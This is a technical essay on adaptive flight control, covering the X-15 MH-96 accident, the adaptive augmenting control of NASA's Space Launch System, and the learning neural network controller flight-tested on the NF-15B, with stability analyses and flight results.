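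The X-15 was especially vulnerable because the same two tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll. If an oscillation in pitch made them move at their maximum speed, they could not also control roll.

### The record on earlier flights

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers all 65 of the system's flights, in which it did well by most measures. Only two lasting failures affected its performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. Pilots rated the aircraft about as highly as the two fixed-gain X-15s in most phases of flight, and more highly where the air was thin. During re-entry, the high gain damped out oscillations before the air became dense. In a simulator, the MH-96 gave acceptable handling even after engineers altered the aerodynamics so much that nobody could fly the aircraft without assistance.

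The MH-96 had trouble with dynamics outside its basic design even before its first flight. The ordinary fixed-gain system had once made the tail surfaces resonate in flight, and the MH-96 used much higher gains. Its engineers added a notch filter, which removes signals near one frequency, but the filter's lag produced new limit cycles. They found an acceptable compromise only after lowering both the maximum and the minimum gain.

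In flight, K was often below its critical value. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contain some oscillation at the frequency the filter passed, so they made the gain changer reduce K unnecessarily. This was usually harmless because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain.

A gain above the critical value was more dangerous. Large, slow signals could drive the electronics to their limits, and a small, fast oscillation on top of such a signal would then not show up in the output. Without that oscillation in its input to bring K down, the gain changer raised K or left it too high. NASA reports two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch was using all the available control. One incident began with a modest pitch command and some simultaneous roll while the pitch gain was far above critical.

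### 15 November 1967

The times below come from Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | A B-52 releases the X-15 at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, arcing in an experiment's motor starts to disturb the electrical system, and continues to do so until 10:33:53 |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports that the computer and instrument malfunction lights are on |
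| 10:31:40 | Adams begins a planned rocking of the wings, exceeds the specified angles, and the nose starts to drift right |
| 10:32:51 | Ground control tells Adams that he is "over the top" at about 261,000 feet |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to manual control of the thrusters |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | After three turns, the aircraft leaves the spin in a 45-degree inverted dive |
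| 10:34:37 | The control surfaces begin to oscillate at 26 degrees per second |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The motor, which drove a probe on the right wing tip, was an ordinary commercial part. It had worked at lower altitudes, but nobody had tested it in thin air, where its high-voltage component would arc. Noise from the arcing disconnected the pitch and roll servos, which Adams re-engaged within about five seconds. The noise also affected the gain changer for much longer.

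Above the atmosphere, the X-15 steered with small rocket thrusters. To save fuel, the MH-96 switched them on automatically when its average gain reached 90 per cent of the maximum, which normally meant that the air was thin, and switched them off when the gain fell to 60 per cent. The noise kept pushing the gain down, so the automatic thrusters were off for nearly all of the flight above the atmosphere, and the cockpit had no indicator to show this. According to Thompson and Welsh, the thrusters also happened to switch back on just before each time Adams was due to manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded and the fault was hard to notice. During development, engineers had seen sharp stick movements cause the same kind of disengagement and had changed the electronics to prevent it, but those changes did not protect the system from the arcing.

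Adams then apparently misread his attitude indicator, which had two modes that looked alike, and used the manual thrusters to turn the nose further off course. The automatic thrusters would have resisted this turn if they had been on. Ground control, whose data had been erratic since 10:31:07, kept telling him he was in good shape. By about 240,000 feet on the way down, the aircraft was flying sideways, and it entered a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and a speed near Mach 5.

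During the spin, the large commands and fast rotation masked the signals that normally reduced the gains, and all the gains rose to their maximum. The spin ended at about 120,000 feet, and because the air at 60,000 feet is more than fifteen times as dense, the gain K needed to drop sharply as the aircraft fell. But the pitch loop became unstable, and commands from the pilot or the system kept the gain changer from reducing K. The tail surfaces swung through a total of 20 degrees at their maximum speed, which works out to about 1.5 seconds per cycle and about eleven cycles before the break-up. Adams had no effective control or damping in pitch or roll, and the growing loads broke the aircraft apart at around 60,000 feet.

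The MH-96 therefore contributed to the accident twice. Its gain was too low above the atmosphere, which removed a protection against the pilot's mistaken turn, and too high in the dive, which prevented a recovery. Without the electrical fault, the ambiguous display and the decisions on the ground, the aircraft would probably not have entered a spin. But it had already come out of the spin when the fatal oscillation began.

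The final instability also differs from the parameter drift in the one-gain example, where a disturbance slowly pushes a working loop towards its limit. In dense air, the loop would have been unstable even with K fixed at its maximum, and the adaptation did not lower K in time.

### The dispute over the cause

Many control engineers treat the crash as a standard example of adaptive control going wrong. In lecture slides, Hovakimyan, a control theorist at the University of Illinois, blames a controller that was stable but not robust. This view was common enough that Jeb Orr, a co-author of the NASA studies, re-examined it in a 2017 paper, *Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65-97 Divergent Limit-Cycle Oscillation*.

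Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky emphasize the missing stability proof in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008). They built a nonlinear, six-degree-of-freedom simulation of the aircraft and a reconstruction of the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces, starting 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted to a heading error of about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spinning dive. The adaptive gains showed a limit cycle.

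They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design. Its baseline was a set of fixed-gain controllers, one for each of ten points along the planned flight path. A Lyapunov-based adaptive law added corrections and kept its parameters bounded. The law also estimated how much of the tracking error came from a control surface reaching the end of its travel, and adapted only to the rest. Without this step, the controller would have adjusted its parameters in response to errors caused by the surface's limits. With the same 80 per cent loss, the new controller completed the flight almost as well as it had with no failure. The paper concludes that a modern controller would have flown all of the programme's roughly 200 flights safely.

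The simulation does not support such a broad conclusion. The simulated aircraft permanently lost most of one surface, but in NASA's accounts the noise disturbed the gain changer and disconnected two servos for a few seconds. The simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, while the real one recovered and then began the oscillation that destroyed it. The simulated actuators had a limit on deflection but apparently none on speed, so the test left out the rate saturation that was central to the real failure. The new controller also measured more of the aircraft's state than the MH-96 did and had a well-designed baseline, so the stability proof alone cannot explain its success. The journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more cautious and examines how the controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

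The NASA Engineering and Safety Center published its review, by Dennehy, Orr, Barshi and Statler, in 2014. In slides on the accident, Barshi and two coauthors of the review conclude that arcing in the untested equipment triggered the accident. They name two causal factors: management had not required environmental tests of the experiment, and neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted the pilot to possible control problems and false data. They list two contributing factors: the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain, and a design that let a failure in the adaptive system interfere with the pilot's control.

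The same slides still implicate the MH-96, attributing the destruction of the aircraft to structural loads from the limit cycle that the adaptive system induced. According to the slides, the oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as he was supposed to, and the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. The slides therefore differ from Dydek and colleagues mainly on which failure to call the cause and on how the electrical fault affected the controls.

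The review also used describing-function analysis, a method from the X-15's time. It replaces a nonlinear part, such as a rate-limited actuator, with the change in size and the delay that the part produces in a sinusoid of a particular amplitude. The engineer then looks for an amplitude and frequency at which a signal would return unchanged after one trip around the loop, which indicates a possible limit cycle. In a NASA feature article, Orr says that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed this case.

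### How much one accident can prove

The accident is little evidence of how often adaptive controllers fail. The X-15 programme made 199 flights, 65 of them with the MH-96. If every flight had been equally risky regardless of its controls, the chance that the single fatal accident would happen to the adaptive aircraft would still have been about one in three.

The crash is much better evidence about a particular mechanism, in which a controller raises its gain until it detects a problem. The MH-96 detected excessive gain only from a small oscillation at one frequency, and it lost that signal when large commands saturated its electronics. A Lyapunov-based law, which adapts to tracking error, would not fail in quite the same way, although Rohrs and colleagues later showed that such laws have serious failures of their own. Any controller that raises its gain until it detects a problem must be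 able to detect it during violent manoeuvres as well as in ordinary flight. Two earlier flights with a brief loss of roll control had already shown that the MH-96 could not always do so.

Thompson and Welsh point out that changes outside the adaptive law, such as faster servos or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, might also have prevented the final oscillation. They still hold that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved", because in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical limitations. They recommend using an adaptive system only if it has distinct advantages over a simpler one, and note that the fixed-gain X-15s had flown satisfactorily beyond Mach 6. Decades later, NASA nevertheless borrowed concepts from the X-15 for the adaptive controller of its Space Launch System rocket.

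## NASA's Space Launch System: adaptation kept within fixed limits

NASA's Space Launch System (SLS) rocket launches the Orion spacecraft towards the Moon. Its autopilot includes adaptive augmenting control, which adjusts a single multiplier on each axis of rotation. The multiplier stays near 1 unless something goes wrong, and it can at most double or halve the controller's response. In *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023) trace the part that detects oscillation back to the X-15, but they rejected the practice of the X-15's MH-96 controller, which raised the gain until a limit cycle appeared.

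The rest of the autopilot is conventional. The rocket steers by swivelling its engines, and the controller calculates the angle using the error in the rocket's orientation, the error's accumulated sum and its rate of change. The gains on these three quantities need to change during the climb because the rocket gets lighter and the air thinner, so engineers prepare a schedule of gains before launch. This method, called gain scheduling, involves no learning because nothing that happens in flight alters the schedule.

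A good schedule handles every variation that engineers expect, so adaptation is needed only for their mistakes. VanZwieten and colleagues list three rockets lost in the 1990s that a similar system might have saved. One was a Conestoga, launched in 1995, whose designers had the wrong frequency for one of its bending modes. The controller and the bending reinforced each other, and the steering oscillated until the hydraulic fluid ran out.

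### The update law

The autopilot multiplies most of the conventional controller's output by a number k. The law that flew on the first SLS mission, Artemis I, was

k = H[ sat( 1 + K_e·y_e − K_s·y_s ) ]

Here sat cuts off any value below 0.5 or above 2.0, and H is a filter that smooths the result. The other terms work as follows:

- y_e measures how far the rocket's response departs from that of a reference model, and it raises k when the rocket is sluggish. A filter first removes any constant part of the error, which could otherwise hold k at its upper limit.
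- y_s measures rapid oscillation in the steering commands, and it lowers k. The autopilot filters out the slow part of the command, squares what remains and averages it. Such oscillation usually comes from bending, sloshing fuel or actuators at their speed limit. NASA calls this part the spectral damper.
- K_e and K_s are constants that set the strength of the two effects.
- The 1 is the value to which k returns when both signals vanish.

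If H is a simple first-order filter with cutoff frequency c, and k is within its limits, the law becomes

(1/c)·dk/dt = K_e·y_e − K_s·y_s − (k − 1)

The last term is leakage, but it pulls k towards 1 instead of 0. With no error and no oscillation, k − 1 shrinks as e^(−ct), so the effects of small disturbances cannot accumulate as they did in the one-gain law. As before, leakage causes a lasting error if the rocket needs a k other than 1 to be stable.

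### Gain margin and the price of the limits

A control loop's gain margin is the factor by which its gain can change before it becomes unstable. Its phase margin is the extra lag it can tolerate, in degrees of a cycle. Engineers usually express the gain margin in decibels (dB), as 20·log₁₀ of the factor, so doubling the gain adds 6.02 dB and halving it subtracts the same amount. Clements's *Time Domain Stability Margin Assessment* gives the minimum margins for the SLS as 6 dB and 30 degrees. A rocket in the atmosphere needs a gain margin in both directions, because too much gain makes the lagging corrections overshoot and too little lets the air turn the rocket off course.

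In the one-gain example with actuator lags, the loop was stable for gains between 1 and 16.2. A conventional controller with its gain fixed at 2 would have a margin of 6 dB downwards and about 18 dB upwards. Multiplying its output by a k between 0.5 and 2 gives a total gain between 1 and 4. Every gain in that range is stable if held fixed, except 1, which is on the stability boundary.

NASA chose the SLS limits for the same reason. The conventional controller must already have a gain margin of about 6 dB, so even if the multiplier k is as wrong as the limits allow, a correctly modelled rocket should be at worst on the edge of stability, provided k stays constant. The match between the limits and the margin is only approximate because k does not multiply the entire control signal, as VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall (2017) point out in *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with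 Adaptive Augmenting Control*.

These limits also restrict how large an error in the plant model the adaptation can handle. One example is again the plant dx/dt = ax + u, without lags, with u = −2kx. If a is 3 instead of the expected 1, the conventional controller fails because its gain of 2 is too low. Under the simplified law with K_e = 1, y_e = x² and no spectral damper, k settles at 1.5 and x at about 0.71. If a is 5, however, stability requires k above 2.5, but k is limited to 2, so x grows without bound. The unlimited law dk/dt = g·x² would bring x to zero in both cases.

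Limiting the adaptation gave NASA a controller that its engineers could analyse with familiar tools. VanZwieten and colleagues argue that a "black box" with many adaptive gains and little connection to classical margins would have been hard to justify on a rocket that carries people, even if it had performed better. For the same reason, they kept the conventional controller intact and made the adaptive part removable.

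### The stability assessment

NASA's usual checks barely tested the adaptation. Linear analysis deals with small deviations, and the square of a small error is negligible, so k stays at 1 in a linear model. k also changed little in simulations of expected flights, because the conventional controller could handle them. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center and the SLS programme therefore carried out a separate assessment from 2014 to 2016, using several methods. Each method had gaps, which VanZwieten and colleagues described in the 2017 paper.

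Fixed-gain sweeps were the simplest method. Engineers held k at values from 0.5 to 2.0 in a simplified linear model of the rocket and calculated how well the loop followed commands and resisted disturbances. The margins shrank somewhat, as they expected, because the conventional controller is tuned for k = 1. This method tests frozen stability, so it leaves out the effects of changing k. The example of the two stabilizing matrices P and Q showed how much such changes can matter.

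The circle criterion allows k to change. To apply it, an engineer cuts the loop at one point and plots its response to sinusoids of every frequency as a curve in the complex plane. With k fixed, the loop is on the verge of instability if the curve passes through the point −1/k. If the loop is stable at k = 1 and the curve avoids the line segment from −2 to −0.5, all fixed values of k from 0.5 to 2 are therefore safe. The circle criterion requires the curve to avoid the whole disc that has this segment as its diameter. If it does, k can vary within the limits at any speed. NASA used this test to judge whether its limits were reasonable, and made it a standard check so that engineers could tighten the limits if the available margin turned out to be smaller.

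VanZwieten and colleagues note that the criterion assumes a memoryless element, whose output depends only on the present moment, while the SLS multiplier depends on past errors and oscillations. This gap is less serious than it sounds because the usual proof of the criterion supplies one Lyapunov function that falls for every k in the range, however k got its value. The test's use of the nominal rocket, which needs no adaptation, is a bigger limitation. The test therefore addresses whether the adaptive part could do harm, but not whether it could save a rocket that differs from its model.

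Lyapunov analysis addressed that question only for the error term and the leakage. Engineers had designed the law largely by judgement, and the original version had no proof. To obtain one, the assessment team had to make the signal that drives k the same as the signal that k multiplies, square the error in the update law, and rearrange the part of the controller that responds to accumulated error. With these changes, the error provably shrinks exponentially to zero, or to a small value with leakage, even if the conventional controller alone would be unstable. NASA then adopted specific recommendations from the assessment in the flight design.

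The proof omits the spectral damper, for which the team knew of no suitable Lyapunov method. Engineers studied the damper with describing functions instead. This helped them choose its settings and remove some unwanted behaviour, but it was not a proof. The Lyapunov analysis also does not include the limits on k. It guarantees that k stays bounded, but the bound may be above 2.

Clements measured margins in a detailed simulation by raising or lowering the loop gain partway through a flight, in 0.2 dB steps, until the rocket's rotation began to diverge. With the adaptive part off, the high-frequency gain margins agreed with the linear predictions to within 0.2 dB. Switching it on raised these margins by about 5 dB on average, so the loop could tolerate roughly 1.8 times as much excess gain as before. It also reduced the phase margin by a few degrees.

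The improvement often fell short of the theoretical 6 dB because of limits on how far and how fast the engines can swivel. In pitch, 300 seconds into the flight, the adaptive part recovered the full 6 dB without these limits but only 4.8 dB with them. The smallest improvement was 2.8 dB, which Clements reports for runs with the engine limits in force, while VanZwieten and colleagues link it to periods when the autopilot injects test signals and makes the adaptation less sensitive. The method is also unreliable for slow instabilities. Some oscillate less than once every ten seconds, and the simulated flight lasts only about 450 seconds, so a diverging oscillation may not have time to become apparent.

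Engineers tested the controller in Monte Carlo runs, large sets of simulated flights that randomly varied about 450 parameters at once, including winds, thrust and fuel sloshing. The adaptive part made little difference. Even when engineers doubled most of the variations, its only notable effect was better yaw control while the two solid rocket boosters were burning out. The runs are good evidence that the adaptation does no harm in ordinary flight. But the doubled set did not include larger errors in the models of bending and engine steering, where a controller that reacts to vibration might be most active.

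The team therefore also wrote 48 stressing cases, simulations designed to push the rocket to or beyond the edge of control. In one, they cut the conventional gains until the rocket became unstable at low frequency. The multiplier rose and held the motion to a small limit cycle, much as expected from the leakage term. In another, a bending mode became unstable. Without adaptation, the engines oscillated until the steering system exceeded its working limit, but with adaptation, the multiplier fell and the steering system survived. These cases are the most direct evidence that the adaptive part is useful, but they cover only failures that the team thought of.

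### A fighter jet that flew like a rocket

Before the assessment, NASA had tested the controller on an F/A-18 fighter jet, in the pitch axis only. In November and December 2013, a research computer on board cancelled the jet's natural pitching motion and made it pitch like a simulated SLS. On each run, the pilot pointed the nose about 35 degrees up, and the SLS autopilot then lowered it at 0.75 degrees per second for about 70 seconds. The jet flew between 95 and just over 100 rocket-like trajectories, depending on the NASA paper.

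*Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (Hanson, Miller and colleagues, 2015) compares runs with adaptation on and off. In one scenario, the simulated rocket met a sudden change of wind while two engines jammed at full deflection. The autopilot recovered with adaptation on, but the rocket was lost with it off. In a scenario with an unstable bending mode, adaptation saved the rocket in simulation but only delayed its loss in flight, where the vibration was stronger than planned. *In-Flight Suppression of a Destabilized F/A-18 Structural Mode* (Wall, VanZwieten and colleagues) describes how the controller also suppressed a vibration of the real airframe that engineers had deliberately made unstable.

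The most informative failures occurred when two pilots steered by hand, on 25 of the trajectories. Quick stick movements contain frequencies that the spectral damper treats as vibration, so k fell, sometimes all the way to 0.5. The aircraft became less responsive and the pilot made larger corrections, which lowered k further. On one run k swung between its two limits, and the pilot reported oscillations that seemed to diverge. The limits on k could not prevent this because the pilot was also adjusting his own response, which had no such limits.

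Hanson and colleagues conclude that manual steering broke the design's key assumption that rapid oscillation means the gain is too high. They advise against combining manual steering with adaptive control without changes. The manual mode was only a prototype, and the pilots found it prone to oscillation even with adaptive control off. The pilots could avoid much of the trouble by steering gently, but a crew would probably take manual control only in an emergency, when gentle steering is least likely.

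### The Artemis flights

Artemis I lifted off without a crew on 16 November 2022, and the adaptive part was active until the main engines shut down. According to VanZwieten and colleagues, k generally stayed within 10 per cent of 1, except in yaw between 110 and 130 seconds after lift-off, as the boosters burned out with slightly unequal thrust. Even then, k remained well inside the range that the Monte Carlo runs had predicted.

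In roll, k moved more than the simulations had predicted, probably because of friction in the bearings on which the main engines swivel. Engineers had long assumed that this friction was negligible in flight. *Flight Performance and Stability of Space Launch System Core Stage* (Wall, Russell and colleagues, 2023) reports that ground firing tests had revealed it before launch. Some models then predicted a limit cycle of about 0.1 degrees in the engine angles, which NASA judged acceptable. The flight data contained small oscillations consistent with friction but no clear limit cycle. The rocket therefore had unmodelled dynamics, but not enough to require much adaptation.

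The flight showed that the adaptive part could be left on during a normal launch without doing harm. The rocket never came close to failing, so the evidence that adaptation would rescue a failing rocket still comes from the jet and from simulations. Fleck, VanZwieten Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Verification and Validation for Artemis I Ascent Integrated Flight Performance Simulation*, found that independent simulations agreed closely with the flight data, but this comparison also covered only a normal flight.

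The second SLS launched Artemis II, with four astronauts aboard, on 1 April 2026. In its initial assessment, NASA (2026) reported that the rocket had performed well and placed Orion accurately, but did not mention the adaptive controller. NASA does not appear to have published whether the controller was active on that flight or what values k took. It was probably active, because it has been a standard part of the SLS autopilot since 2012.

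## NASA's F-15 with a neural network that learned in flight

The SLS autopilot adjusts only one number on each axis. In 2006, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme tested a controller in which three small neural networks adjusted a total of 23 weights while a pilot flew the aircraft. The aircraft, the NF-15B, was a heavily modified F-15 fighter with extra control surfaces, called canards, in front of its wings.

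The neural network was meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, write that pilots who landed severely damaged aircraft were usually both very skilled and very lucky, and that adaptive control might reduce the need for skill and luck. A wrong configuration can be as dangerous as damage. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, cites a B-1A bomber that crashed in 1984 after its wings changed their sweep angle without the matching transfer of fuel, which made the aircraft too unstable for its control system to handle.

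The F-15 team wanted the networks to soften the initial jolt of a failure, restore the normal response to the pilot's commands, and stop pitch commands from also rolling the aircraft. They aimed to improve flying qualities by one level on the three-level scale that test pilots use.

### Two generations of network

The first generation learned a model of the aircraft. During flight, an algorithm estimated the stability and control derivatives, which are numbers such as the pitching moment that each degree of tail deflection produces. A network trained before the flight supplied the values for a healthy aircraft. Phelan reported in *Flight International* that another network learned the differences between these values and the estimates during the flight, and could add nodes to itself while learning.

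The second generation's networks responded directly to the error between the aircraft's motion and that of a reference model, whatever the cause, without using a model of the damage. The reference model converted the pilot's stick movements into a desired rotation rate and acceleration. A conventional controller added a correction, U_dd, based on the error in the rotation rate, the accumulated sum of that error and its rate of change. The network added another correction, U_ad. A step called dynamic inversion then used a simplified model of the aircraft in reverse to find the surface deflections that would produce the commanded acceleration.

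If that simplified model were exact, the aircraft would follow the reference model without help from the network. When a tail surface jams, the inversion calculates the wrong deflections, and the network has to learn the difference.

### What the update law guarantees

Each network was a weighted sum, U_ad = Wᵀ·B_a, where W is the list of weights and B_a is a list of inputs such as commands, errors and a constant. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, give the law for updating the weights:

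dW/dt = −G·(Z·B_a + L·|Z|·W)

G is the learning rate, and Z is a learning signal that combines the tracking error, its integral and its derivative. The first term changes a weight fastest when both its input and the error are large. The term with L is a form of leakage proportional to the error. It limits the growth of the weights but vanishes when the error does, so the network keeps what it has learned when tracking is good.

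A version with one weight shows what such a law can guarantee. Let e be the reference rate minus the actual rate. Suppose that the damage changes the aircraft's acceleration by W*·B + ε, where W* is the ideal weight and ε is a remainder, never larger than ε₀, that the network cannot represent. The error then obeys

de/dt = −Ke + (W − W*)·B − ε

where K is the gain of the conventional controller. With Z = e, take the Lyapunov function V = e²/2 + (W − W*)²/(2G). The terms that contain B cancel, as the unknown a did in the one-gain example, leaving

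dV/dt = −Ke² − eε − L·|e|·W·(W − W*)

The product W·(W − W*) is never less than −W*²/4, so V falls whenever |e| is greater than (ε₀ + L·W*²/4)/K. V also falls when the weight is very large, unless e is zero, in which case V is momentarily constant. The error and the weight therefore both stay bounded. But the error need not go to zero, because V may rise while the error is small. The error would converge to zero if ε and L were both zero, but setting L to zero while ε is not zero would allow the weight to drift.

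The Lyapunov proof behind the F-15 design likewise guarantees that tracking errors and weights stay bounded. In this example, the bound depends on W* and ε₀, which nobody knows after an accident. Jacklin and colleagues say more generally that engineers cannot use the theory to calculate either the final error bound or the time needed to reach it.

In *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Tiwari used a computer algebra program to check a model of this type of controller. If the network's approximation error stays within 1 in the model's units, the tracking error always returns to 1 or less, whatever the damage, inputs and starting weights. Proving that the weights stay bounded required the stronger assumption that the damage and the network's inputs are constant, but a real controller's inputs change whenever the aircraft manoeuvres.

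The flight software also did not meet two conditions of the simple proof. The cancellation requires every weight on an axis to respond to the same error signal, but the second-generation design gave each input its own learning gains and dead zone. The proof also assumes that corrections take effect immediately, but signals between the network and the flight computer took four or five computing steps, or 50 to 63 milliseconds.

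### A proof about the learner and a monitor for the data

Researchers at West Virginia University proved a stronger result for the first-generation network, a self-organizing map whose nodes move towards the data they represent and form connections that reflect the data's shape. They showed that the network is globally asymptotically stable while it learns from a fixed set of inputs, so it settles to a stable representation of the data from any starting point. Their proof uses a Lyapunov function of the network's own state that roughly measures how badly the map fits the data.

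In the simplest case, there is one node, w, and one data point, m. If w moves a tenth of the way towards m at each step, V = (w − m)² shrinks by 19 per cent per step, wherever w starts. But if m also moves one unit per step in the same direction, w ends up ten units behind it, and V settles at 100 instead of zero.

This proof shows that the learner converges, but it does not include the aircraft. A network could converge to an accurate description of an aircraft that was already out of control. The proof also assumes fixed data, which does not hold when the network is most needed, because an aircraft failure changes the data abruptly and every later manoeuvre changes it again.

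The researchers therefore proposed monitoring the network during flight. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues describe a novelty detector for the data and a stability monitor for the learning in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*. The novelty detector transforms data from normal flight, encloses them in the smallest possible sphere, and treats any point outside it as abnormal. The transformation allows the boundary to curve around the original data. The stability monitor calculates four Lyapunov-like functions that measure different aspects of the mismatch between the network and its data. The mismatch should fall while the data are fixed, so a sudden rise suggests that the data have changed or the network is failing to learn them.

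They fitted the detector to 40 seconds of normal flight in an F-15 simulator and tested both tools on two failures, each introduced halfway through a run of about ten seconds. In one, the left half of the horizontal tail, called a stabilator, stuck at 3 degrees. In the other, the right aileron lost half its surface. The novelty scores peaked after each failure and were higher for the damaged aileron. The stability monitor's functions spiked at each failure. With the stuck stabilator, they fell close to zero within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds, but they took longer to recover with the damaged aileron.

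These results show that the tools can detect large, abrupt failures, but two runs provide little evidence about slow faults or false alarms. A low reading from the stability monitor means only that the network fits its data, and a good fit may not be enough to control the aircraft.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues built a different monitor for the second generation. It calculates a confidence interval around the network's output. In simulation, the interval was narrow in normal flight, widened sharply after a canard failure, and narrowed again as the pilot's commands gave the network more data. A wide interval could warn that a correction was uncertain, but a correction can also be wrong when the interval is narrow.

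NASA protected the aircraft in flight with a simpler device that did not assess the learning. The networks ran on one computer with no backup, so the most serious risk was a sudden, sustained command for full deflection. Larson, Burken and colleagues found in simulation that fixed limits reacted too late (*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*). In one case, a limit switched the network off at 6 g (six times the normal force of gravity), but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

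They added a "floating limiter", a window that slowly follows the network's command. The command can change quickly inside the window, but if it stays at an edge, the limiter slows it, stops the learning and then returns control to the conventional controller. This limited the same failure to about 2.3 g. The limiter can contain a bad command even if no one knows why the network produced it, as long as the conventional controller can still fly the aircraft.

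### Three things to prove about a learner

Jacklin and colleagues argue that anyone verifying a learning controller must prove that its learning is convergent, repeatable, fast enough, and stable.

Convergence is hard to prove because many learners use gradient descent, which can stop at a local minimum, where the error is lower than at nearby settings but not the lowest possible. The starting point determines which minimum the learner reaches, and there are usually many minima when a network has more parameters than the plant has degrees of freedom. Engineers cannot ensure the same starting point every time, because a pilot may have to switch on the learning in mid-flight or restart it after a computer fault. Good control can also stop the learning early by leaving too little variation in the data.

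The second-generation F-15 network avoids part of this problem. Its output is a weighted sum, so with fixed data its squared error has no local minima worse than the global minimum. But if the data do not vary in enough directions, many sets of weights fit equally well, as they did in Åström's analysis of the Rohrs counterexample. Those sets may behave differently in the next manoeuvre.

The time to learn depends on the number of updates and how long each one takes to compute. Faster computers shorten each update and make more sophisticated algorithms practical. According to Jacklin and colleagues, however, no general method guarantees convergence within a given time without assumptions about the starting conditions and the plant. Those assumptions are hard to justify after unexpected damage.

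Stability is difficult to prove because it depends on the learning gains. Engineers can simulate a particular gain in a particular flight condition, but a controller with several inputs and outputs needs many tests in each of many conditions. Lyapunov analysis can cover all of these cases at once, but it is hard to apply to realistic aircraft, and a bound of unknown size may not satisfy a pilot.

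### Flight tests with a destabilized aircraft

NASA could make the aircraft less stable on command by changing how its canards moved. The canards normally move with the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, and the team could multiply this movement by a chosen number. A multiplier of 1 is normal, 0 keeps the canards fixed, and a negative value reverses their movement. Bosworth measured the margins below, and the gain margins are for a loss of gain.

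| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, network off | Gain margin, network on | Phase margin, network off | Phase margin, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 0.6 dB | not yet flown | 12° | not yet flown |

At a multiplier of −1.5, an 18 per cent loss of gain would have destabilized the aircraft without the network, compared with 44 per cent with it. With the network, the aircraft also followed its reference model more closely, but not closely enough to meet the programme's criterion.

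Bosworth calculated the margins with the network on by holding the weights at their average values during the test manoeuvre, so the table is evidence of stability with frozen weights. The weights did not settle, especially after the larger failures. When the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre that moves the stick back and forth at increasing frequency, with the failure set at −1.5, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. It became easier for the aircraft to follow the reference model, but the rising gain reduced the margin against excessive gain, and Bosworth warns that it could eventually have excited vibrations in the airframe. The update law did not measure this margin and would have responded only once oscillations had begun.

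Burken and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the choice of inputs. The pitch and roll networks each had an input containing U_dd, the conventional controller's correction, which depends on the same error as the learning signal Z. In the simplest case, where U_dd = K·e and Z = e, the first term of the update law is −G·K·e², which never changes sign. This has the same form as the one-gain law dk/dt = g·x², apart from the sign. The weight keeps moving in the direction that increases the loop's gain.

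The delay made this worse by causing tracking errors that no weight could remove. Those errors increased the gain, which led to oscillations that increased the gain even faster. The designers had contained the growth with limits on the weights and wide dead zones. They set each dead zone to 120 per cent of the error they saw when a healthy simulated aircraft made moderately aggressive manoeuvres.

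### Flight tests with a jammed tail

The dead zones caused trouble in the other set of tests. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes flights in which the left stabilator froze at its normal position, or 2 or 4 degrees from it. A pitch command then produced only half the intended pitching moment, and the aircraft rolled faster than it pitched. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control).

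On the first attempt without the network, Pilot A rated the handling 6 for approaching the formation position and 5 for holding it precisely. When the pilot later flew with the same failure again, both ratings improved to 3. The pilots had learned to compensate, partly by moving the stick diagonally without realizing it. This left the network little room to improve the ratings. It also meant that the pilot and the network were adapting at the same time, and that pitch and roll varied together in the network's training data.

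Turning the network on brought no consistent improvement. In one of Pilot A's flights, the pitch response became noticeably quicker and the unwanted roll fell by about 30 per cent. But Pilot B experienced sideways oscillations in two of three tests and rated precise control in roll at 7 in both. For a stabilator frozen at its normal position, Burken and colleagues report average ratings for precise control of 4 without the network and 5 with it, but say a firm conclusion would need more ratings.

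Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights from one of the bad flights into a linear model and changed them one at a time. The main cause was a pitch weight of 0.33 that fed roll commands into pitch. A weight in the roll network could have corrected the problem by moving from −0.15 to −0.5, but it did not move because the roll errors stayed inside its dead zone, even during the oscillation. In Pilot B's remaining test, that weight had moved further and there was no oscillation. The three jammed positions made almost no difference to the aircraft's dynamics in these manoeuvres, so the differing results showed that the learning was not repeatable.

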